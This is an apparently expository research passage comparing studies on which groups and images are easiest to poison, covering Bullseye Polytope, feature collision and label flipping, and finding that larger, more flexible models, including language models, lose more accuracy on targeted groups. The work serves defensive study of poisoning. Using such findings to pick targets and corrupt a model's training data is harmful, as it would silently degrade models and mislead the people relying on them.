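Rose and colleagues found that a group's accuracy and loss hardly predict its vulnerability, while Xu and colleagues found that an image that the model consistently classifies correctly is usually harder to poison. These findings conflict partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Rose and colleagues looked for a correlation across all groups except the worst-classified ones. Xu and colleagues mostly compared images at the extremes, and when they used random images, the correlation for gradient matching almost disappeared.

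The type of model doesn't fully explain the rest. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues froze a network trained on different images and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using 250 CIFAR-10 images per class. They chose targets that the classifier labeled correctly at the end of every clean run. Even among these, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the high-scoring images and 95% of the low-scoring ones. Feature collision, an attack that makes poisoned images resemble the target in feature space, succeeded on 1% and 28%. A score computed over the whole of training can therefore be informative for a linear classifier too, at least on features from a deep network.

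A model's flexibility affects which groups an attacker can isolate. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped labels within groups in three datasets and compared models of different sizes. When two thirds of a group's labels were false, the largest models lost more accuracy on the targeted groups than the smallest ones did: 89% more on the Adult dataset, 45% more on internet comments and 22% more on photographs of celebrities. For the group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, a very small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

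A simple model has to use much the same boundary for neighbouring groups, so their correct labels limit how far the boundary can move. A flexible model can bend the boundary around one group, so the other groups' labels constrain it less. If a model treated every group separately, a group's loss difference would come only from its own examples. The group's size and label consistency should then predict the difficulty much better than they did for a support vector machine.

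Larger groups lost more accuracy in these experiments, partly because they received more false labels. Gupta and colleagues flipped the same share of labels in each group, so a group of 5,541 comments received about 3,700 false labels and the group of 314 received about 210. Accuracy fell by an average of 79 points in the first and 48 in the second. The smallest groups lost almost no accuracy, probably because the models didn't apply a handful of false labels to the group's other members. Rose and colleagues instead counted all the poison needed to reach a fixed result, so the two findings about size don't directly contradict each other.

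Local measures are also more useful when an attack targets a single example instead of a group. If a test example lies just inside the boundary, a tiny shift is enough to misclassify it, and the surrounding data has little effect. Misclassifying half of a group usually takes a larger shift, so the influence of the other examples matters more. The results of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, since final confidence was a partial guide to single predictions even in linear models.

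Xu and colleagues measured ease throughout training, which may be the most interesting difference. Early on, many examples together determine how a model's weights change, so the model tends to get an image right from the start if the image resembles much of its class. It may learn an unusual image only later, from a few similar ones, and still end up equally confident. A high score might therefore mean that many training examples support the image's label, which would also make the loss difference large. This would explain why planes with almost the same final confidence differed so much in vulnerability.

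That explanation is still a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many training images supported each prediction. One could test it by computing their score, the loss difference and the number of supporting examples for the same images on the same classifier. If the score no longer predicted vulnerability among images with equal support, it would be a proxy for support from the surrounding data rather than a measure of a separate kind of ease.
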